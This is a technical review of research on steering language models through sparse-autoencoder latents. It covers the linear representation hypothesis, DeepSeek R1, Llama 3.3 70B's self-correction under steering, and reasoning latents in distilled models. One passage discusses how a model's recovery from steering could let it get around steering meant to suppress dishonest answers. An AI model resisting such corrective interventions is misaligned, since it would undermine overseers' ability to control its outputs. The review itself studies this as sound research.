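Labeling a latent assumes that its direction means one thing, and that pushing further along it gives more of the same. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports a counterexample. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. In the form Hewitt criticizes, the length along a direction gives the intensity of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

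Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that adding v at each strength steers a language model toward a different task. One task is writing responses with a negative tone. Each strength works only for its own task. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, while their sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

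If that is possible, then a transcript at one strength can't establish what the same direction does at another, and an experiment that increases two latents together may not show a combination of their effects. *Steering grids* found milder versions of both problems in latents that nobody had trained to produce them.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that his vectors are artificial. According to this objection, gradient descent will find strange directions if someone trains for them, just as it finds images that fool a classifier, while an SAE's directions come from the model's ordinary activity. Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural, and notes that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averages of activity. He invites critics to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude his examples, and allows that such a definition may exist.

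I think the objection is stronger than Hewitt allows, at least for labels. He proves that later layers *can* read one direction in four ways, but he doesn't estimate how often they do so for SAE directions. He also accepts that some directions may really be linear. We can check how a given latent behaves by steering it at several strengths on unrelated prompts, which takes little compute compared with training the SAE.

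Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* starts with steering vectors and looks for the matching latents. If a vector that makes the model write about a concept also encodes that concept, then decomposing the vector with an SAE should turn up the latent labeled for it. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, with four ways of making the vectors and at five layers. The matching latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

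Unreliable labels could again explain this result, since many of the concepts came from AxBench and so from automatic descriptions. In that case, a transcript that matches a label is not enough evidence on its own. If the labels are mostly right, the vectors that steer toward a concept consist largely of latents other than those that fire on it.

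## DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B: models that recover from steering

Steering a latent strongly enough usually makes a model's text incoherent. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, reported that past a certain steering strength, DeepSeek R1 stopped showing the steered behavior and answered normally again. Its text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suspected that reasoning training caused this recovery, but in 2026 another group measured a related effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which has had no such training.

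### Two latents in DeepSeek R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, one trained on a custom set of reasoning text and the other on a large set of math solutions. The settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* gives the size of the math SAE. It has four latents for each of the 7,168 numbers in R1's residual stream, or 28,672 in total, and keeps the 128 largest activations on each token. That is tiny next to the 34 million latents of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, so each latent may have to cover a broad concept. (The first upload of the other SAE was wrong, and Goodfire replaced it on 17 April.)

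In the first example, Goodfire asked R1 "What is 1024 times 2?" and turned up latent 22286, labeled "Division", to make R1 divide 1,024 by 2 instead. This worked at settings of 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the second, Goodfire asked "What is the meaning of life?" and turned up latent 15072, labeled "Answer Quickly", to make R1 think for less time. This also worked at 5, 6 and 7 on a scale up to 10. Without steering, R1's answer covered the views of philosophers, religions and science.

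The division example resembles the addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model treat a product as a sum. The example supports the latent's label well, because the question gives R1 no reason to divide. But Goodfire gives only one prompt per latent and chose both examples. The post also doesn't define the unit of strength, so a strength of 6 on R1 can't be compared with 6 times a latent's maximum activation on Claude.

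### Steering failed during the opening phrase

Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only when it began after R1 had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,".

Goodfire's explanation is that such opening phrases were so common in the traces R1 was trained on that the model effectively treats them as part of the prompt. Its evidence is where R1's attention sinks, tokens with far stronger activity than normal, appear. Models usually have these at the very start of a response, but R1 also had them towards the end of the opening phrase. The active latents also changed sharply between the prompt (including the opening phrase), the rest of the trace and the final answer.

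The attention sinks may also explain part of the failure more simply. If the vectors at those tokens are much longer than usual, a push of fixed size changes them proportionally less. That can't be the whole explanation, because a push that starts at the first token normally continues on every later token, where Goodfire found that steering works. Steering the opening seems to have spoiled what followed, but the post doesn't describe the failed responses.

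One could test this by prefilling R1's usual opening and steering from the next token, then repeating this with an unusual opening of equal length. If steering works only after the usual opening, the wording matters. If it works after both, R1 probably just needs a few tokens before it can be steered.

Some methods steer only at the start. Xie's steering on Gemma had almost faded out by the ninth token, so on R1 it would probably end before the opening phrase did.

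### Too much steering brought back the normal answer

As a researcher steers more strongly with a latent for dogs, most models write more and more about dogs until the text becomes incoherent. With some of R1's latents, Goodfire saw the steered behavior disappear and the original behavior come back before the text became incoherent.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 "implicitly recognizes a state of confusion" when its activity is disturbed too much, then stops and corrects course. Reasoning training might encourage this, since reasoning models often abandon a line of thought that isn't working and try another. Goodfire had not seen either effect in non-reasoning models, but wrote that it hadn't yet systematically investigated how often they occur or what causes them.

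Backtracking is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A model that writes "wait" after a failed calculation may only be responding to the text of that calculation, which is in its input, whereas Goodfire claims that the model responds to a disturbance in its internal activity.

If R1 answers 2,048 again, that is stronger evidence of a return to normal than a long reasoning trace under "Answer Quickly". A damaged model would be unlikely to reach the right number by accident, but a mildly damaged one might produce a long trace by rambling.

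Goodfire later steered another reasoning model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Its post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that the company recorded the model's activity on 3 billion tokens overnight, trained an SAE on the recordings, and could turn latents up and down in real time while the model was reasoning. The post is mostly about engineering and doesn't report whether the opening phrase or the return to normal appeared again.

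### Can the effect disappear without any self-monitoring?

A steered behavior can fade at high strength for purely mathematical reasons. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified model in which steering acts just before the model picks its next word. Each word z has a score ℓ_z, and the steering direction raises that score by an amount s_z for each unit of strength α. The probability of the word is then

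p_z(α) = exp(ℓ_z + α s_z) / Σ exp(ℓ_w + α s_w)

where the sum runs over all words w. For most words, this probability rises to a peak and then falls, because some other word has a larger s and eventually overtakes it.

Suppose the model had only three words to choose from when answering the multiplication question. "2048" has a score of 4 and an s of 0, "512" has a score of 1 and an s of 1, and "division" has a score of −6 and an s of 2.

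| Strength | "2048" | "512" | "division" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Steering works at a strength of 5, but at 10 the model stops dividing and just writes "division", which looks like the usual fixation on one topic. This matches half of Goodfire's observation, since the behavior appears at medium strength and disappears at higher strength.

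The other half, the recovery, doesn't fit this theory. The average s of the likely words only increases with strength, so a word whose probability has started to fall never recovers, and "2048" can't come back. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models, but their theory covers dense vectors and leaves out the layers after the steered one. Those layers can respond to a push in more complicated ways, so the theory doesn't rule out a return to normal. But R1's later layers would have to do something beyond this simple competition between words. They might compensate for the push, or just be unaffected by a vector unlike any they received in training, and neither requires the model to recognize confusion.

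### Endogenous resistance in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of recovery that is easier to count. They asked a model an everyday question, steered it toward an unrelated topic, and checked whether it stopped, said it had gone wrong and started again. They call this endogenous steering resistance because the correction comes from the model itself while the steering stays on.

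In the main example, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while a latent for lists of human body positions was boosted. The model wrote that the method depends on the position of the body, and told the user to lean forward and count each "ting" or "zap". Partway through, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100. The second scored 75, losing points partly for a stray reference to Snell's law, which is about light.

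The team used 38 such questions and five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They added a latent's decoder direction at every token of the answer. They chose the latents at random, after excluding those that were naturally active for the question and those with abstract labels. Because latents differ in how strongly they steer, the team tuned the steering strength for each one until first attempts averaged a score of 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into attempts, counting a new one only where the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt.

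Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. The new attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all answers, which is the resistance rate. The four smaller models were all below 1%. With steering off, the team found no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the steering causes them.

The table shows what happened to Llama 3.3 70B when the team changed the prompt or switched off certain latents.

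| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | Started over (%) | Started over and improved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Told to stop if it goes off-topic | 31.7 | 14.8 |
| 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 26 random latents set to zero | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The prompt instructed the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed that it was drifting. This quadrupled the number of restarts, but about half of them improved the answer with or without the instruction. The prompt seems to make the model try again more often without making it better at recovering. It had a smaller effect on the smaller models.

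To find the 26 latents, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled the model's normal answers so that each question was followed by the answer to a different one. They then looked for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Setting all 26 to zero cut restarts by 25% and left the quality of first attempts about the same. As a control, the team removed random latents matched to the selected ones on how often and how strongly they fire, and this didn't reduce restarts.

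The team first called the 26 latents "off-topic detectors", but that name fits only some of them. Eight were more active on on-topic answers, and removing only those eight reduced recovery about as much as removing the other 18. One has a label about acknowledgments sections, presumably in academic papers, and another is about programming language syntax. The current version of the paper calls the latents "self-correction-associated" and does not claim to have found a monitoring circuit. In a test on 20 new questions, removing all 26 also lowered the resistance rate, from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with only about 240 answers per condition, that is a difference of about three answers.

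The strength sweep is also weak evidence of where recovery peaks. The team reports that recovery peaks slightly below the calibrated strength and fades at higher strengths as the text becomes repetitive. However, each strength had only about 226 answers, and the peak resistance rate was 1.0%, or roughly two successful recoveries.

### What sets off the restart

In a control that bears directly on Goodfire's idea, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the steered model's off-topic answers, gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, and let it continue without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

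The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in restarts, because the team needed long off-topic answers and so left out questions where the steered model corrected itself early. Even so, the model starts over when it merely reads a bad answer that seems to be its own, with nothing disturbing its internal activity. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the model doesn't need an internal monitor to restart.

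They argue that staying on topic after the correction is harder to explain, because the steering is still pushing the model off topic. In 447 successful recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on average (on a different scale from the main experiment). When they instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored only 30.4. Without such a passage, the model's text scored 8.7. So about half of the improvement comes from having recent on-topic text to follow, and the rest needs another explanation.

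They suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful text to continue from than a generic passage, or that self-correction may engage mechanisms such as the 26 latents. Selection may also account for part of the gap, because the recovery had already succeeded in all 447 cases, while the continuations used for comparison could succeed or fail.

A second control shows that recovery doesn't depend on SAE latents. When the team steered with 62 vectors built from random Wikipedia articles, the resistance rate was 3.6%, nearly the same as with latents. This also makes one weakness in the study less serious. The SAE came from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, but the team added its directions at layer 33 because that gave clearer results. A direction from one layer may mean something different in another, so the latents' labels may not describe exactly what the steering did. But the team only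 needed steering that took the model off topic.

### Does recovery require reasoning training?

Recovery from steering, at least in the form McKenzie and colleagues measured, doesn't require a model to be tuned for reasoning or trained to correct itself. Llama 3.3 70B recovered, and they describe it as having had neither kind of training. They can't say whether its size, its architecture or some other part of its training makes it different from the smaller models.

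A weaker version of Goodfire's hypothesis could still be true, in which reasoning training makes recovery more common. McKenzie and colleagues found some indirect support for this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on made-up answers that go off topic, then include an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. The more such examples the training data contained, the more often the steered model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Reasoning training includes a lot of text with "wait" and "let me try again", so reasoning models may well learn to restart more often in the same way.

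The two groups may also have measured different things. Goodfire describes R1 returning to its original behavior at strengths above those where steering worked. Llama recovered at strengths where steering worked, partway through an answer that had already gone wrong, and the study counted only restarts that the model announced. The Llama team also tried a judge meant to catch silent recoveries, but discarded it because it labeled many answers as recoveries when a human did not. If R1 silently went back to multiplying, the Llama study's method would not have counted it.

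Other studies inject a concept into a model's activity and ask the model whether it detects anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeed about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied detecting anything. The prompt made a large difference, as it did for Llama's restarts. When the Qwen model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training can make much smaller models reliable at detection.

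*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes what such results mean, arguing that there is no evidence that the models' reports track the intervention itself. A model could answer correctly by picking up some sign of steering, without monitoring its own states. Even if models can detect steering, Goodfire's hypothesis also requires R1 to change its answer as a result.

Whatever its mechanism, recovery could help or harm safety. Goodfire warns that a model might get around steering meant to suppress dishonest answers. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point and add that recovery could protect a model against someone who steers it maliciously. They tested only harmless topics, so nobody knows yet whether Llama would resist being steered toward, or away from, harmful content.

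### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs two models that differ in reasoning training and as little else as possible. Llama 3.3 70B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are one convenient pair. However, the distilled model was trained to copy R1's traces, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) leaves open whether steering results on distilled models carry over to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. R1 and DeepSeek V3, which share a pretrained base, are a better but much more expensive pair.

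A researcher would give R1 and V3 the same fixed text, for example the multiplication question followed by "1024 times 2 is", and increase the steering strength in small steps until the output is incoherent. At each step they would record the probabilities of "2048" and "512" as the next word. The model hasn't generated any steered text at that point, so it has nothing off-topic to react to. If the probability of "2048" falls and then recovers in R1 but not in V3, reasoning training has changed the model's direct response to steering. If it recovers in both, recovery doesn't require reasoning training. If it recovers in neither, but R1's full answers still return to normal, R1 is probably correcting itself based on what it has already written.

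The full answers need the control McKenzie and colleagues used, in which the model continues from the steered text with steering off. They also need an unsteered baseline, because R1 often writes "wait" without steering, whereas Llama never restarted in the unsteered runs.

Even if "2048" recovered only in R1, this wouldn't show that R1 recognizes confusion, since its later layers might respond little to such an unusual vector. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help separate these explanations. If R1 has a general signal for disturbed activity, the same latents should respond to many different large steering vectors, and setting those latents to zero should prevent the recovery.

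## DeepSeek-R1-Distill: latents for doubt and re-checking that lengthen reasoning

Goodfire shortened R1's reasoning by turning up its "Answer Quickly" latent, but showed this on only one question. Galichin and colleagues tried to lengthen reasoning on hundreds of problems. They looked for latents that make a reasoning model doubt itself, consider alternatives and re-check its work, then turned these up one at a time and measured how long the model reasoned and how often it was right. They published the work in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

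The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on text that R1 had written. The model reasons in R1's style at about 1% of R1's size. The SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens, half from chatbot conversations and half from R1's reasoning about math, science, code and puzzles.

### Ten words and a score

To find latents for reasoning, the team first chose words that mark when the model is reasoning. It ranked words by how much more often they appeared in R1's solutions than in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, dropped most words that are also common in books, and picked ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The team kept "but", which was too common to pass the filter, because earlier research ties it to reasoning. "But" and "another" count only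 when capitalized, since in lowercase they usually don't signal reasoning.

The ten words seem to matter. When the team stopped the model from writing any of them, its score on AIME 2024, a hard American math competition with 30 problems, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 93.2% to 86.6%. Banning ten random words instead lowered the AIME score by 4.7 points and the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, averaged over ten random sets.

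ReasonScore ranks latents by how much of their activity falls near these words. It splits the tokens of R1-style text into two groups. The group R contains every token in a short window around one of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three after. The group ¬R contains everything else. With μ(i, R) for the average activation of latent i on the first group, the score is

ReasonScore_i = [μ(i, R) / Σ_j μ(j, R)] × H_i^0.7 − μ(i, ¬R) / Σ_j μ(j, ¬R)

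Each fraction is latent i's share of all the SAE's activity in that group. H_i measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten words:

H_i = −(1 / log 10) Σ_r p_i(r) log p_i(r)

Here p_i(r) is the fraction of the latent's activity that occurs around word r. H_i is 1 if the ten words share the activity equally and 0 if all of it occurs around one word.

Suppose a latent accounts for 0.5% of the activity near reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4%. If it responds equally to two of them, H is 0.30, the first term shrinks to 0.22%, and the score drops to about 0.12%. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.1%. The score therefore filters out detectors for single words, but a latent for hesitation words in general would pass. Later work on Gemma 3 pursues this objection.

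### From 65,536 latents to ten

The team computed the score on 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3% of latents, about 200. The scores decline smoothly below that cutoff, so the team chose it to keep the set small enough for people to read through.

They then inspected all 200 by hand. A latent passed if its concept was reliably present when it fired, it fired in varied reasoning tasks, and the words it promoted made sense for reasoning. They sorted the 46 latents that passed into uncertainty (such as latent 61104), exploration (25953) and reflection (4395 and 46691).

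Finally, they steered with each of the 46 latents at twice its maximum activation and scored the model on MATH-500. Nine latents raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. The ten latents in the main experiment are the nine that raised accuracy plus latent 3942, which they added because it made the answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

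So even among latents that look like reasoning latents to a careful reader, most didn't help.

### What changed in the answers

The main experiment added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered each problem four times, and the majority answer counted. Lengths are average reasoning tokens, in thousands.

| Latent turned up | AIME 2024 (%) | Length | MATH-500 (%) | Length | GPQA Diamond (%) | Length |
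|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The abstract reports better performance (+2.2%) with longer reasoning (+20.5%), but these two MATH-500 figures come from different latents. Steering latent 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points and lengthened the reasoning by only about 5%. Steering latent 16778 lengthened the reasoning by 20.5% and raised the score by 0.8 points. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, came from latent 61104, which shortened the reasoning on all three tests.

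Longer reasoning didn't consistently bring better answers. Latent 16778 produced the longest reasoning on MATH-500 and GPQA, but the smallest gains among the latents that improved accuracy there.

The labels didn't predict length well either. Steering with latent 3942 shortened the reasoning by 10% to 15%, though its label seemed to suggest longer answers. GPT-4o, which described the latents from steered text, had grouped it with those that make the model address edge cases explicitly.

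### Are the gains real?

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 13.4-point gain is four more problems solved, 20 instead of 16. The other three latents in the table each gained one problem. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.7%, or 14 problems, for the same model on the same competition without steering. The settings may have differed, but a two-problem gap between unsteered runs makes a four-problem gain from the best of ten latents look much less impressive.

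The team picked nine latents because they raised the MATH-500 score, then reported their scores on the same benchmark. Some latents will pass such a filter by luck. As a hypothetical, if two runs of the same model disagreed on 20 of the 500 problems, with each disagreement equally likely to favor either run, a latent with no effect would come out at least three problems ahead about a quarter of the time. Among 46 such latents, 11 or 12 would do so, and the team found nine. The team could have measured the real number of disagreements by running the unsteered model twice.

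AIME and GPQA were not used in the selection, so they are the fairer test. All four latents in the table scored above the unsteered model on AIME, and three did on GPQA. This is some evidence that the gains are real. But every latent is compared with the same unsteered run, so if that run scored slightly low by chance, all the gains would be overstated.

The steering table labels the unsteered baseline "majority of four", but the word-ban table reports the same six numbers as single attempts. The baseline was probably a vote. Otherwise the steered models would have had an unfair advantage, since voting usually raises scores. Fang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each MATH-500 problem from the unsteered model, and 495 of the 4,000 were wrong, so a single attempt succeeds about 88% of the time. The baseline's 93.2% looks more like the result of a vote. If so, the mistake is in the word-ban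 experiment, and some of the drop from banning random words may come from comparing single attempts with a vote.

The biggest gap is the lack of a control that steers with random latents at equal strength. Random latents appear only in an appendix, which shows that the 200 candidates have counterparts in other layers more often than random latents do (39.5% against 24.0% at layer 15). On Phi-3 Mini, steering with an unrelated latent lowered benchmark scores about as much as steering with the refusal latent. Without the same test here, we can't tell whether the extra length comes from doubt in particular or from steering the model in almost any direction.

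### When is longer reasoning overthinking?

When steered with latent 16778, the model wrote about 800 more tokens per MATH-500 problem and solved four more of the 500 problems. It already solved 466 without steering, and on those, longer reasoning could only add unnecessary tokens or turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In one published transcript, steering lengthened the reasoning without changing the answer, while in another it led to a correct answer. The unsteered model counted the r's in "strawberry" in a few sentences and got three. The steered model spelled the word out repeatedly, settled on two, abandoned that answer, considered the pronunciation, and eventually got three as well. The other transcript's question is how many different faces are possible with a Mr. Potato Head toy that has several sets of parts and optional hair. The unsteered model left out the bald option, also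 made a multiplication error, and answered 24. The steered model checked whether being bald counts as an option, included it, and correctly answered 64.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell such cases apart by measurement. It cuts a reasoning trace at each line break, adds a sentence that forces the model to answer immediately, and records the first point where the answer is correct. It classes everything after that point as overthinking, which it calls verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if the final answer is wrong.

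The tests mostly used models that reason about images. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, but this isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. Ordinary methods of stopping models earlier cut verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce harmful overthinking.

Caldarella and colleagues found that harmful overthinking was more common in free-form answers (24%) than in multiple choice (11%). If the result came only from models having many chances to be right by accident as they change their answers, multiple choice should have the higher rate, because lucky guesses are easier there. Caldarella and colleagues also found harmful overthinking in text-only models.

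Using the same procedure to force an answer at each step, with and without steering, would show how many problems steering corrects and how many it loses. Galichin and colleagues report only final scores, so a net gain of four problems could mean four corrected and none lost, or 14 corrected and ten lost.

Reasoning can also get longer when researchers turn a latent *down*. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's outputs. They reduced each of the three latents with the most total activity during reasoning on easy math problems, by 10% to 100%. With latent 28634 suppressed, the model tended to keep writing instead of finishing. It used more of the phrases that usually signal self-monitoring, but the text was more repetitive and less informative. Suppressing any of the three latents also damaged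 the math formatting.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra text as compensation for the disruption. Whether or not they are right, a longer trace full of "wait" can be a sign of damage, so length alone doesn't show that a latent controls careful reasoning.

### Do these latents exist before reasoning training?

Galichin and colleagues also claim that their latents appear only in models trained to reason. To test this, they trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it read ordinary web text. They then continued training the SAE in two steps, switching the text to R1's reasoning traces in one and the model to the distilled one in the other, and tried both orders. At each step they counted how many of the 46 latents had a counterpart, meaning a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original.

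| Model the SAE reads | Text | Counterparts found |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Web text | 0% |
| Reasoning model | Web text | 0% |
| Base model | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning model (text switched first) | Reasoning traces | 60% |
| Reasoning model (model switched first) | Reasoning traces | 51% |

The third row is the most informative. In the second row, the SAE was trained on text with little of R1's style of hesitation, so it would not be expected to learn latents for that style. In the third row, the base model processed plenty of text in that style, and still almost none of the latents appeared.

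But the method misses many latents. The last two rows use the same model as the original SAE and the same kind of reasoning text, so ideally nearly all the latents should appear, but 40% to 49% are missing. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the cause is fine-tuning the SAE instead of training it from scratch. They also note that the latents' directions might rotate during fine-tuning, which would make a latent look absent when it had only moved. A false-negative rate of 40% or more makes the zeros less reliable, but it can't by itself explain a jump from 4% to 60%.

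Ward, Lin and colleagues got a contrary result using dense steering vectors instead of an SAE. They had GPT-4o mark the sentences in R1's reasoning where it backtracks. They then computed a vector from the layer-10 activations of the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a five-token window that starts 12 tokens before each such sentence. The vector therefore reflects the text before the backtracking, usually the start of the previous sentence.

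Adding this vector to the distilled reasoning model made it write "Wait" and "But" much more often. Adding it to the base model it came from did not cause backtracking. A vector computed from the reasoning model's activations was similar (cosine similarity above 0.7) and also caused backtracking only in the reasoning model.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already keeps track of something relevant to backtracking, and that reasoning training teaches the model to act on it. They don't know what it is. They tested whether it was something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. According to the logit lens, the vector doesn't directly promote the word "wait". It had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other reasoning behaviors, although noise alone slightly increased the number of backtracking words. This matters for Galichin's experiment, which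 didn't compare against noise.

The two findings are compatible if they concern different stages of the same process. Ward's vector comes from layer 10 and precedes the hesitation, while Galichin's latents come from layer 19 and fire around the words that express it. Reasoning training could leave the earlier signal mostly unchanged and build a new connection from it to those words. In that case, the strong version of Galichin's claim, that reasoning training creates the model's representations of doubt, would be wrong, but certain latents at layer 19 could still have no close match in the base model. A simple further test would be to add Galichin's latent directions to the base model. If it started to re-check its work, the connection couldn't be new.

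### Latents just before "wait"

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. It learns a single list of latents, each with one decoder direction per model, so it can compare the models more directly than two separate SAEs can. A latent is shared if its direction is sizable in both models, and specific to one model if its direction in the other is close to zero. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on layer 15 of the distilled model and its base model.

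They wanted the latents that make the next word more or less likely to be "wait". With M for the total probability of the different spellings of "wait", a latent's contribution is the drop in M when the latent is set to zero. Doing this separately for every latent would be slow, so they approximated it:

m_j ≈ f_j × (d_j · ∇M)

This is the latent's activation f_j times the rate at which M changes along its direction d_j in the reasoning model. They averaged this product over 620 reasoning traces, each cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 latents that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it.

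Many of the latents that promote or suppress "wait" are shared between the base and the reasoning model, which fits Ward's idea of reuse. Some exist only in the reasoning model, and more of these suppress "wait" than promote it. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this way of sorting latents isn't fully reliable.

They then steered with each of the 100 latents on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Many of the promoting latents made the model write "WaitWaitWait". The suppressing latents had more varied effects. With latent 188, the model got stuck repeating "I don't know". With latent 744, it kept proposing to go back to the original problem and start over. Steering latent 25929 in one direction made the model wrap up and answer, and steering it in the other made it look for other possibilities.

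For four latents, the team also measured the effect on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering only the first 100 tokens because longer steering degraded the text.

| Latent turned up | Selected for | Accuracy (%) | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | – |
| 188 | Suppressing "wait" | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Suppressing "wait" | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppressing "wait" | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Promoting "wait" | 61 | +45% |

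All four latents made the answers longer, including the one that had made the model conclude. For the first three, accuracy stayed within three problems of the baseline. Latent 31748, which had made the model digress into half-remembered facts and news stories, lengthened the answers most and reduced the number of correct answers by 20.

Troitskii and colleagues scaled the pushes to 1.5 times the length of the activity vector, more than twice the relative strength of the largest standard push in *Steering grids*. The reasoning was probably longer because the model had to recover from 100 tokens of "I don't know", much as Llama 3.3 70B started over after reading off-topic text. If so, a random push of equal size might also lengthen the reasoning, but the team didn't test one.

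### Steering toward a chosen strategy

A model can hesitate without doing anything useful, so it is more practical to make it do something specific, such as checking an answer by a second method. Fang and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) chose five such strategies: re-reading the problem, planning the next step, backtracking, verifying with a different method, and trying out a hypothesis. They used the distilled Llama model and Qwen3-8B, with SAEs of 65,536 latents on each model's last layer.

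SAE-Steering selects latents in two stages. The first takes little compute and uses a short list of keywords for each strategy, such as "another", "example", "case" and "approach" for verification. For each latent, the logit lens gives the ten words that its direction promotes most. The latent passes if at least two of them are keywords and each gets a large enough boost. This removes more than 99% of the latents and leaves 143 for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen across the five strategies.

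The second stage tests each latent that passed the first by steering with it. The team takes 50 partly finished solutions to old AIME problems, has the model continue each one for 512 tokens with and without steering, and asks GPT-4o to count how often the strategy appears. The latent's score is the share of solutions where steering raises the count. The team sets the steering strength by starting high and lowering it until the text stops repeating itself.

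For the final test, three language models voted on whether the strategy had become more frequent. They agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. The table gives the success rates, averaged over both models and all five strategies.

| Method | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the keywords directly | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting a written instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
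| Dense steering vector | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE latent | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The latents beat the dense vectors by 14 and 15 points, which the abstract gives as "over 15%". In AxBench, by contrast, dense vectors beat latents, and prompting beat both. Part of the reason must be that the second stage keeps only latents that have already steered successfully. Written instructions also work less well in the middle of a long reasoning trace than at the start of a short conversation.

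Fang and colleagues used their first stage and ReasonScore each to select the same number of latents. On the Llama model, 61% of the latents from their first stage could control a strategy, compared with 33% of those from ReasonScore; on Qwen, the figures were 52% and 27%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because ReasonScore wasn't designed to separate five strategies. But the results agree with Arad and colleagues' finding that a latent's effect on the output is a better guide to steering than the text it fires on.

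They also argue that their latents do more than promote keywords, because promoting the keywords directly worked much less well. In one example, promoting keywords made the model write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, while the latent made it look for another approach. However, the main experiments steer at the last layer, after which the model only rescales the vector and converts it into word scores. Steering there only changes how likely each word is, and the chosen words then shape the text that follows. The latent's advantage at that layer therefore has to come from a better list of words with better weights. The team's tests on Qwen are stronger evidence that latents do more than promote keywords, because latents from the middle-to-late layers also steered well, and their effect does pass through further layers.

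### Correcting wrong answers

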